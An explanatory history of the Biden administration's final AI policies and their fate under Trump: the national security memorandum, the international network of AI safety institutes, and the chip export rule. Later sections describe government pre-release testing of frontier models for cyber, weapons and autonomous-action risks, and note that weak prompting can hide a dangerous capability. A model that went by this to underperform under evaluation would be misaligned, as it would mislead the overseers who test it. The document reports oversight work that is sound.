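# The Biden administration's last AI policies, October 2024 to January 2025, and what became of them

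## How a president's policies end or last after a change of administration

Between late October 2024 and January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration issued a national security memorandum on artificial intelligence, convened an international network of government AI safety institutes, and published a rule that set worldwide licensing for exports of advanced AI chips. It also issued several smaller orders and rules. Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's main AI order, took office on 20 January 2025. By December 2026, a new memorandum had replaced Biden's, the network had changed its name, and the Commerce Department had repealed the chip rule without enforcing it.

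Whether Biden's officials meant these measures to outlast them is a separate question from whether the measures did last, though legal form is relevant to both. Entrenchment here means designing a policy so that a later administration finds it difficult or slow to undo. Some legal forms leave little room for this. *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports the view of the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, that a new president can reverse a good deal quickly but cannot repeal a statute alone.

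### What it takes to undo each legal form

An executive order is a published presidential directive to federal agencies. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves, but a later president can normally revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. The later president only has to issue another order. In 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they could not be forced to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009.

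Executive orders can outlast a president because a successor has to act to revoke them. The Congressional Research Service quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that a new order on budget earmarks was one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with."

A presidential memorandum ends or lasts in the same way as an executive order. In 2000 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, advised the White House that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title, and that it survives a change of administration until a president acts on it. A national security memorandum, which goes to defence, intelligence and related agencies, is therefore as easy to revoke as an executive order. The law requires the government to publish most executive orders, but a memorandum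 can stay partly or wholly secret.

Federal agencies issue guidance to explain how they will act, or how they would like others to act, without changing the law. Agencies can change guidance without the procedure that regulations require. For this reason, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, left guidance out of its recommendation *Midnight Rules* (2012).

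An ordinary regulation is slow to remove because of the procedure required by the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency publishes a proposal, takes and considers public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. People harmed by the rule can then sue. To repeal the rule, the agency normally has to go through the same steps again, which often takes a year or more. An interim final rule has legal force from its stated date, and the agency takes comments only afterwards. Once in force, it is a regulation like any other, and a new president cannot remove it by signature alone.

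The U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control functions from both notice-and-comment rulemaking and the usual review by courts. The related system of arms-export controls is excluded because the government treats it as a foreign affairs function, according to *Exclusion of functions from the Administrative Procedure Act* in the Code of Federal Regulations. There is also a practical reason to avoid advance notice, since foreign buyers could stockpile a chip if the government gave months of warning before restricting it.

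The exemption lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, impose a far-reaching rule without proposing it first, and withdraw it just as abruptly under the next president. BIS still has to publish the repeal, because the exemption does not extend to the Act's publication requirement. An export rule is therefore somewhat harder to undo than an executive order, mainly because officials must draft and clear a document, but much easier to undo than most regulations. Non-enforcement, in which an agency leaves a rule on the books but announces that it will not apply it, takes even less work.

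A statute is the strongest of these forms because only another statute can undo it. Congress sometimes gives a president's order the same protection by writing its terms into law. Richards gives the example of sanctions on Russia, which began as executive orders and which a president can now lift only through the procedure Congress set.

The weakest forms in law are voluntary agreements with companies and informal arrangements with other governments. If an agency agrees with an AI developer to test its models before release, either side can generally walk away. If several governments agree to share research on testing, the United States can stop attending. Yet these arrangements have a kind of resilience that an executive order lacks. Revoking a presidential directive does not automatically end a company's agreement with an agency, and foreign governments can carry on meeting whatever Washington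 decides. (A treaty would bind the country more firmly, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.)

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to cancel regulations than ordinary legislation. Agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. For a period of 60 Senate session days, the Senate can pass it without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void, and the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless Congress authorises that.

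Presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own administration's rules, so the Act matters mainly just after a new president takes office. It works then because of its lookback provision, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Congressional Review Act* (2024). When an agency submits a rule within the last 60 working days of a session in either chamber, the next session gets a fresh review period, as though the rule had arrived on that session's fifteenth day. In July 2024 the service estimated that the window would open around 1 August. The House Parliamentarian later fixed it at 16 August 2024 to 3 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Rules submitted in the last weeks of Biden's term, after 3 January, needed no lookback because they went straight to the new Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers.

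Congress used the Congressional Review Act once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and three times in 2021, according to Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). In 2025 Congress and Trump used it to cancel a record 22 actions. Of these, 18 were environmental and none was an AI rule or export control, according to The Regulatory Review's table, *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026). The Act's bar on reissuing a cancelled rule may be one reason not to use the Act when a new administration wants to replace its predecessor's rule with its own.

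Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office until the last day of Biden's term, writes in *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the administration deliberately finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the start of the lookback period, when new rules can be cancelled by the next Congress. Congress cancelled two of the more than 100 major rules that the administration issued during that period without a court-approved deadline. Revesz supervised this work, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center also describes a spring rush that protected the highest-priority rules. The administration therefore knew how to shield a rule from the next Congress, but it issued the chip rule five months too late to do so.

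The Congressional Review Act does not cover presidential orders and memoranda. Agency guidance is more vulnerable to repeal under the Act than it used to be. In 2025 Congress used the Act to cancel six land-management plans, the oldest from 2022. The agency that issued the plans had never submitted them as rules, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that they were rules.

### Biden's AI policy in early October 2024

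Most of the administration's AI policy at this point rested on a single order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies dozens of tasks, from writing safety guidelines to recruiting AI specialists. Defense One (2024) reported that by summer 2024 the order had led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in high-risk areas such as benefits, and to a final rule on discrimination in health programmes.

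Its most demanding provision for industry used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private companies for national defence. Companies developing the most capable general-purpose models had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights and how the company protected them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and computing power. The 10^26 threshold was above the estimated training computation of any model then public, so Biden was aiming at the next generation. Although the duty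 fell on private companies, it depended on a presidential instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, and a successor could easily withdraw that instruction.

In the same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. The institute would evaluate advanced models and support the department's duties under the order. A former staff member recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the institute's main aim was to design and run the tests that AI companies had already agreed to in voluntary commitments to the White House. Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to become the institute's first director in February 2024.

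The AI Safety Institute was small, with funding of no more than $10 million, according to the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). That was the least announced by any of the governments it compared. But OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test major models before release, according to the center's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. By the end of October 2024, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in the institute's research consortium.

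The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute by administrative decision, not under a statute, so it could also rename, redirect or close it. On 21 October 2024 a technology trade association and an advocacy group, ITI and ARI (2024), wrote to the leaders of Congress asking them to authorise the institute in law before the end of the year. More than 60 organisations signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Committees in both chambers had already approved bipartisan bills to do this, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither became law.

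Trump promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In its platform of 8 July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) wrote: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation." In the order's place, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The party pledged to repeal only the order, and the platform's short passage on AI mentioned neither the AISI nor chip exports. An official drafting policy that October could therefore reasonably expect a Republican president to repeal the order but be unsure about the other policies.

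### Signs that a measure was meant to last

Four kinds of evidence help to judge whether officials designed a measure to survive them. None is conclusive.

If officials wrote or said at the time that a policy should guide the next administration, that is strong evidence of its purpose. Recollections from after the transition are weaker evidence, because people who explain a policy once they know its fate have reputations to protect.

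A policy's legal form can also suggest that officials wanted it to outlast the administration, but only if they had a choice of form. A regulation takes more effort to undo than an executive order, so choosing a regulation when an order would have worked is some evidence of that aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security changes its licensing requirements by regulation under any president, so its use of a regulation for chips is little evidence that anyone was planning for the change of administration in January 2025.

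Some policies also set deadlines that fall after the inauguration. If a report is due in July 2025, for example, the new president's staff must either produce it or decide to drop it. Such deadlines are weak evidence of what the outgoing administration intended, because any large project begun late in a term will have them.

The fourth is commitment by parties outside the executive branch (companies, foreign governments, Congress, unions). They may keep to a policy after an administration loses interest in it, or protest when it ends. The same transition produced an example outside AI. The Washington Examiner, in *How Biden's last-minute roadblocks are hamstringing Trump*, reported that the Social Security Administration agreed with a union in late November 2024 to preserve telework for more than 40,000 employees until 2029, and that the Education Department signed a similar deal, running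 to 2030, three days before Biden left office. The Trump administration said it did not regard the contracts as a barrier to its return-to-office order.

Designing a measure to last is not necessarily misconduct. Mendelson's *Agency Burrowing* (2003), a law review article on rules and hiring late in a president's term, challenges the common view that these are power grabs and argues that some can make agencies more responsive and accountable.

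Another explanation for late measures is that they were delayed. ACUS studied the "midnight rules" of past administrations of both parties and found a few that officials may have timed to avoid accountability. Most had been under way long before the election, or came out when they did because of deadlines the agency did not control. The 2025 cancellations fit this pattern. Of the 13 cancelled rules that agencies had submitted to Congress in the usual way, five had deadlines arising from lawsuits.

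Ordinary delay could also explain the timing of the national security memorandum. Order 14110 had called for a draft within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the final text on 24 October, twelve days before the election. Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence that an administration was trying to entrench its policies. Both explanations can be true of one document, since officials may add provisions to protect a policy in the final drafts of a project that was late for ordinary reasons.

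### Timeline, October 2024 to January 2025

- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which covers the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies and gives the AISI a role in testing models.
- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election. Republicans take the Senate and keep the House.
- 20–21 November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
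- 3 January 2025: The new Congress convenes.
- 13 January 2025: BIS releases its worldwide chip-licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, as an interim final rule.
- 14 January 2025: Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which appears in the Federal Register (2025) three days later.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and, as a note in the U.S. Code records, revokes Order 14110 the same day.

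## The national security memorandum of October 2024

Biden issued his national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It gives instructions to federal agencies and puts no obligations on private companies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it that morning at the National Defense University in Washington, to officers and officials who would have to carry it out. Most of the text is public, but a classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI and other sensitive matters.

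Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counts more than 80 tasks that the memorandum requires of agencies. Sullivan explained the scale of the effort in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI, and that the United States could have the best models and still fall behind if a rival's military and intelligence services put AI to use faster.

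### The three aims and their deadlines

The first aim of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is to keep the country ahead in developing AI. Biden declared it a national security priority to let foreigners with AI skills enter and work in the United States, and he told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every legal power they had to bring them in. He asked his chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centres and the power plants to supply them. He set no deadline for this task, and followed it up with an executive order in January 2025. Intelligence agencies had to give more attention to foreign spying on the AI industry and list the weak points in its supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners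 access to training techniques or model weights.

The second aim is to get national security agencies to use AI, especially frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems near the best performance of their time. The tasks under this aim concern hiring, purchasing and sharing computing power. For example, a working group had to propose changes to purchasing rules so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, credits the White House with picking the right obstacles but notes that agencies had known about them for years and had struggled to remove them. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found that the military part did not specify which applications the most advanced models would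 make possible and left out the smaller models that run on drones.

The memorandum gave much less detail on its third aim, international governance. The only task with a deadline in that section was for the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

Thirty of the memorandum's tasks had deadlines counted from 24 October. Two were due before Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and three more were due two days later. The table lists the main deadlines, along with one from the companion framework the White House published the same day as the memorandum.

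| Due | President on that date | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov 2024 | Biden | Defense Department and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Set up a working group on buying AI |
| 8 Dec 2024 | Biden | Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | Form a group to coordinate AI policy for national security |
| 23 Dec 2024 | Biden | All agencies under the framework | Appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board |
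| 22 Jan 2025 | Trump | National Security Council staff and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Recommend intelligence priorities that cover threats to the AI industry |
| 22 Jan 2025 | Trump | National security adviser | Convene agencies on faster visa processing |
| 21 Feb 2025 | Trump | National Security Agency; Energy Department | Develop testing of models for cyber risks; for nuclear risks |
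| 21 Feb 2025 | Trump | State Department | Write the strategy on international norms |
| 22 Apr 2025 | Trump | AISI | Pursue tests of two frontier models; issue guidance and benchmarks |
| 22 Apr 2025 | Trump | Heads of departments | Issue rules on AI risk for their own agencies |
| 22 May 2025 | Trump | Working group on buying AI | Recommend changes to purchasing rules |
| 21 Jul 2025 | Trump | AISI; Energy Department | Send the president first annual reports on model testing |
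| 21 Jul 2025 | Trump | Seven departments and agencies | Report on everything done under the memorandum |
| 17 Apr 2026 | Trump | White House science office and others | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

CSIS analysts pointed out before the election that whoever won, a new president would be in office when many of these deadlines arrived. Biden had already withdrawn from the race, so his staff knew other people would do most of the work they were assigning.

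### The AI Safety Institute and the testing of models

A senior official told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that the memorandum "serves as a formal charter" for the AISI. Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. He also told the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" for unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems' ability to act autonomously. Where appropriate, the tests would also cover risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

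The institute's first concrete task was to seek to test at least two unreleased frontier models by 22 April 2025. It had to assess whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the creation of other models with these abilities. It would then share the results with the developer and the national security adviser, along with any measures that might reduce the risk before release. The work was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a company could refuse.

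The AISI also had to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks by the same April date. John Miller of the trade association ITI thought the testing deadline was realistic because the institute was already working with developers. But he told Roll Call (*Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*, 2024) that it was reasonable to ask how the two timetables would fit together, since the guidance might not arrive until the tests were due.

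Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to send the AISI its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If the AISI or another agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the AISI would tell the developer. Each agency, not the AISI, would judge whether an AI system was good enough for soldiers or intelligence officers to use.

Some tests require secret information, for instance to check whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. Biden divided this classified work by subject:

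- **Cyber.** The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government systems, had to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. Its AI Security Center would do the work with the AISI.
- **Nuclear and radiological.** The Energy Department led here, mainly through the agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. It had to seek to develop a testing system with automated tests, tools for people to probe models by hand, and a secure way to transfer companies' models to its facilities. By 22 April 2025 it had to be able to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The tests would cover the model as delivered and, where appropriate, versions that the department had modified to bring out more of its abilities.
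- **Chemical and biological.** No single agency led. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AISI had until 22 May 2025 to write a plan for future classified tests, and the Energy Department until 21 July to start a pilot project that could run them. Their plan had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, another CSET researcher, counted eight tasks due within a year for which the AISI was wholly or partly responsible. He warned that it lacked the money and staff to do them, and that its division of labour with agencies such as the NSA was unclear. The lack of resources was the more serious problem for so small an institute, since the memorandum came with no funding and made every task depend on what Congress provided.

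The AISI's new charter was also weaker than the statute that ITI and its allies were seeking. When a reporter on the White House call asked whether the administration would make companies' voluntary commitments binding, an official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum dealt with the government's own commitments.

### The companion framework

Those promises are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applies when agencies use AI as part of a national security system, the legal term for computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. It covers all kinds of AI, not just the frontier models that the memorandum concentrates on.

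It begins with prohibited uses. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone. AI may not make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Agencies also may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that this last rule restated existing policy.

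Several of the prohibitions are conditional. Agencies may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they have tested the system rigorously and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. They may circulate intelligence analysis based entirely on AI if they warn the reader.

The category below prohibited uses covers "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety, civil rights or democratic values. Examples include tracking a person in real time using only biometrics for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and designing or handling dangerous biological material. The White House left autonomous weapons to an existing Defense Department directive.

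From 22 April 2025, agencies had to have minimum safeguards in place for every high-impact use of AI, including existing ones. They had to document each system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. They also had to check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They had to train operators, including on the danger of trusting the system too much, and make a named person accountable for decisions. An agency that used AI in decisions about its own staff, such as hiring or dismissal, also had to tell them when AI had contributed to a decision against them and let them appeal.

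Each agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or privacy, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Agencies had to give the national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses every year, but the only waiver figures they had to publish were the total and the number still active. CSIS considered the waiver power a significant increase in the authority of chief AI officers in the national security agencies.

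Sullivan argued that safeguards would speed up the use of AI, because officials who are unsure what the law allows tend to avoid new tools. He compared the safeguards to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that agencies would "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, said the policy did "not go nearly far enough" to protect people from dangerous and unaccountable systems.

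The text largely supports the ACLU's complaint. The officials who approve AI uses, waive safeguards and investigate misuse all work for the executive branch, usually in the same agency, and the framework gives nobody a right to sue. The White House did require agencies to have privacy and civil-liberties officials who report directly to agency leadership, and to publish those officials' annual reports as far as secrecy allowed.

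The framework was also easier to change than the memorandum, because the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of senior officials just below cabinet rank, could amend it without the president's signature. The committee could update it as the technology changed, but a new administration could also loosen the safeguards without revoking anything. Biden limited this a little by listing in the memorandum what the framework "and any successor document" had to contain, including prohibited uses, minimum safeguards and a process for waivers.

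### Why the memorandum came out in October

In Executive Order 14110, the White House had put the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of drafting the memorandum. Their draft was due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, but the order set no deadline for the president's signature. Biden signed the memorandum 90 days after the draft was due.

The memorandum was publicly known months before its release. According to CSIS, Maher Bitar, a senior National Security Council official, said publicly in June 2024 that part of it would stay classified. In July civil-society groups wrote an open letter about the "forthcoming" memorandum (Brennan Center, 2024). They warned that many national security programmes had vague standards and that nobody had meaningfully tested whether they worked. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post dealing with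 military AI, told Roll Call that the tasks and deadlines resulted from months of detailed discussion among agencies. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, said on the podcast *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration’s AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024) that he thought the document's breadth was enough to explain why it took until October.

All this suggests an ordinary delay. The late signature also worked against any plan to lock the policy in. If Biden had signed a draft on 26 July, 11 of the 30 dated tasks would have fallen due while he was still president, including the NSA's and the Energy Department's testing programmes and the State Department's strategy. Because he signed in October, all but two fell due under his successor.

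The memorandum's drafters seem to have been thinking beyond January 2025. Seven departments and agencies and the group of chief AI officers had to report on their progress every year "for at least the next 5 years". But this is poor evidence that the drafters wanted to entrench the policy against Trump in particular. When Biden signed the memorandum, his vice-president, Kamala Harris, could still have won the election, and a five-year programme would have made just as much sense under her.

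### Forecasts of its survival

Before the election, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expected a Trump administration to "just pull the plug" on the memorandum, since it grew out of an order that the Republican platform had promised to repeal. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Roll Call that both parties agreed on the need to understand how AI might contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

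Castro was right that the two documents were linked politically, but their legal link was weak. NSM-25 borrowed its definitions from Order 14110 but was a separate directive, so revoking the order would not end the memorandum.

Gavoor predicted that much of the policy would "undoubtedly" survive and that the civil-rights provisions were most at risk. He thought any lasting change would come less from the text than from agencies reorganising their work around it and companies designing products for national security customers. CSIS also considered a partial repeal possible. Trump had said in September that he wanted to double the country's electricity capacity to compete with China on AI, which was close to what Biden was asking for.

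Shaw made the most detailed forecast, in January 2025, after the election. He expected Trump to remove the provisions on bias and discrimination, to keep or expand those against Chinese espionage, and to continue the work on energy without Biden's emphasis on clean power. He was unsure about skilled immigration, which divided Trump's advisers. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they were voluntary for companies, unlike the reporting duties in Order 14110 that conservatives had attacked.

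Shaw also saw two ways his forecast might fail. The new administration might find it simpler to repeal the whole memorandum than to sort through its provisions. Or, if the subject was not a priority, Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it and leave the document in place. Trump replaced the whole memorandum with NSPM-11, but not until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

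## The November 2024 meeting of AI safety institutes

Just under four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Trump had won the election two weeks earlier. The AISI became chair of the Network. In the same weeks, it was expanding its testing work at home and waiting to see whether Congress would establish it in law.

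### From Seoul to San Francisco

According to TIME, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit that Britain hosted, and other countries followed. At a second summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models and creating tests.

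The Network's ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but were not included. The last of the ten places went to Kenya, which had not endorsed it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the membership in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

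The governments had therefore settled on the Network and its membership before anyone knew who would win the American election. As with the memorandum, the late launch is poor evidence that Biden's officials were trying to bind Trump. But they left the new administration in charge of a project that had barely started. Members had not yet decided how to run the Network or how often to meet, and they were preparing for a summit in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks after the inauguration.

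### What the members adopted

The meeting was technical and included AI developers, academics, civil-society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists three topics: synthetic content (images, audio, video and text made by AI), testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

In their mission statement, the ten members described the Network as a forum for technical expertise that would help them reach a common understanding of AI risks and ways to reduce them. They agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practices, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development.

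The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is more specific. Its members agreed that a risk assessment should have six qualities:

- **Actionable:** it leads directly to measures against the risk, for example by comparing results with a level of risk that the assessor set in advance.
- **Transparent:** the assessor publishes methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
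- **Comprehensive:** it covers a broad range of harms and uses several methods.
- **Multistakeholder:** people from outside government and outside computer science contribute.
- **Iterative:** the assessor repeats it during development and after release.
- **Reproducible:** an independent evaluator could obtain the same result.

The members did not say what level of risk was too high or what a government should do about a model that exceeded it. They also kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments."

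Nothing the Network adopted in San Francisco was binding. A member that ignored the joint statement would break no law or treaty.

Governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million, all of it for research on the risks of synthetic content, including fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children.

| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in the current fiscal year |
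| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These amounts total about $11.3 million if South Korea and Australia are counted for one year only. The American third was less firmly tied to research on synthetic content than the rest, because USAID could also use it to fund other work on the safe use of AI in the countries it helped. It was also the pledge most vulnerable to the change of president, since it came from a single year's budget and the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

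### The first joint test

Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights are public. They wanted to learn how much a tester's methods affect the score, so it did not matter that the tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise.

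All three teams tested the model on a set of primary-school maths problems, showing it eight worked examples and having it reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4% accuracy and the British 94.8%, but the Singaporean team got 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and in how long an answer it allowed. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

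The three teams also got different results on a reading test in which some questions had no answer in the text, to see whether the model would make one up. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two had given basic ones. Debugging could not resolve this disagreement, because each score was accurate for the way that team had used the model. This is a serious problem for safety testing, because a tester who puts little effort into the instructions may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has one.

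The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all the worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap. They concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, something a network of governments could arrange more easily than one institute.

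The three institutes recommended that testers agree on methods, and on how to report negative results, before they start. The results of the Network's next exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, came out on 10 February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists all nine other members as participants, but not the United States.

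### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

China was not in the Network, and Biden dealt with it separately. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November, he and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The companion framework to the memorandum had already set this rule for American agencies, so only China's agreement was new. The commitment was a single sentence in the readout, which mentions no way for either country to check the other's compliance.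 The two leaders did not define human control.

### The task force and the tests of new models

On the first day of the San Francisco meeting, the AISI announced a task force of American agencies called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The AISI chaired it. The other members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The agencies would jointly develop new tests and assess models for risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

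NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the task force as a way of carrying out the memorandum. The task force also partly addressed the complaint that the memorandum had not made clear how work should be divided between the AISI and agencies such as the NSA. It survived the change of administration, and by May 2026, when the institute had been renamed CAISI, it had participants from more than ten agencies.

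The AISI got access to unreleased models through agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements also covered testing after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

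The institute carried out its first two published pre-release tests with its British counterpart. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each company received the findings before it released its model. The institute published the Claude results on 19 November and the o1 results on 18 December.

The testers asked the models questions and also had them work as agents. In the agent tests, a model received a task and a description of some software tools, reasoned about what to do, and proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command on an isolated computer system and returned the output to the model, which proposed the next command. This continued until the model finished or reached the limit on steps. The testers compared each model with similar ones already available.

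| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
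| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are small, and some may be within the margin of error. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the main exception for o1 was cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the comparison models could. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, so a better-adapted version might have scored higher.

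In biology, only the American institute published results. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. When the testers gave it specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it without tools would have underestimated its abilities.

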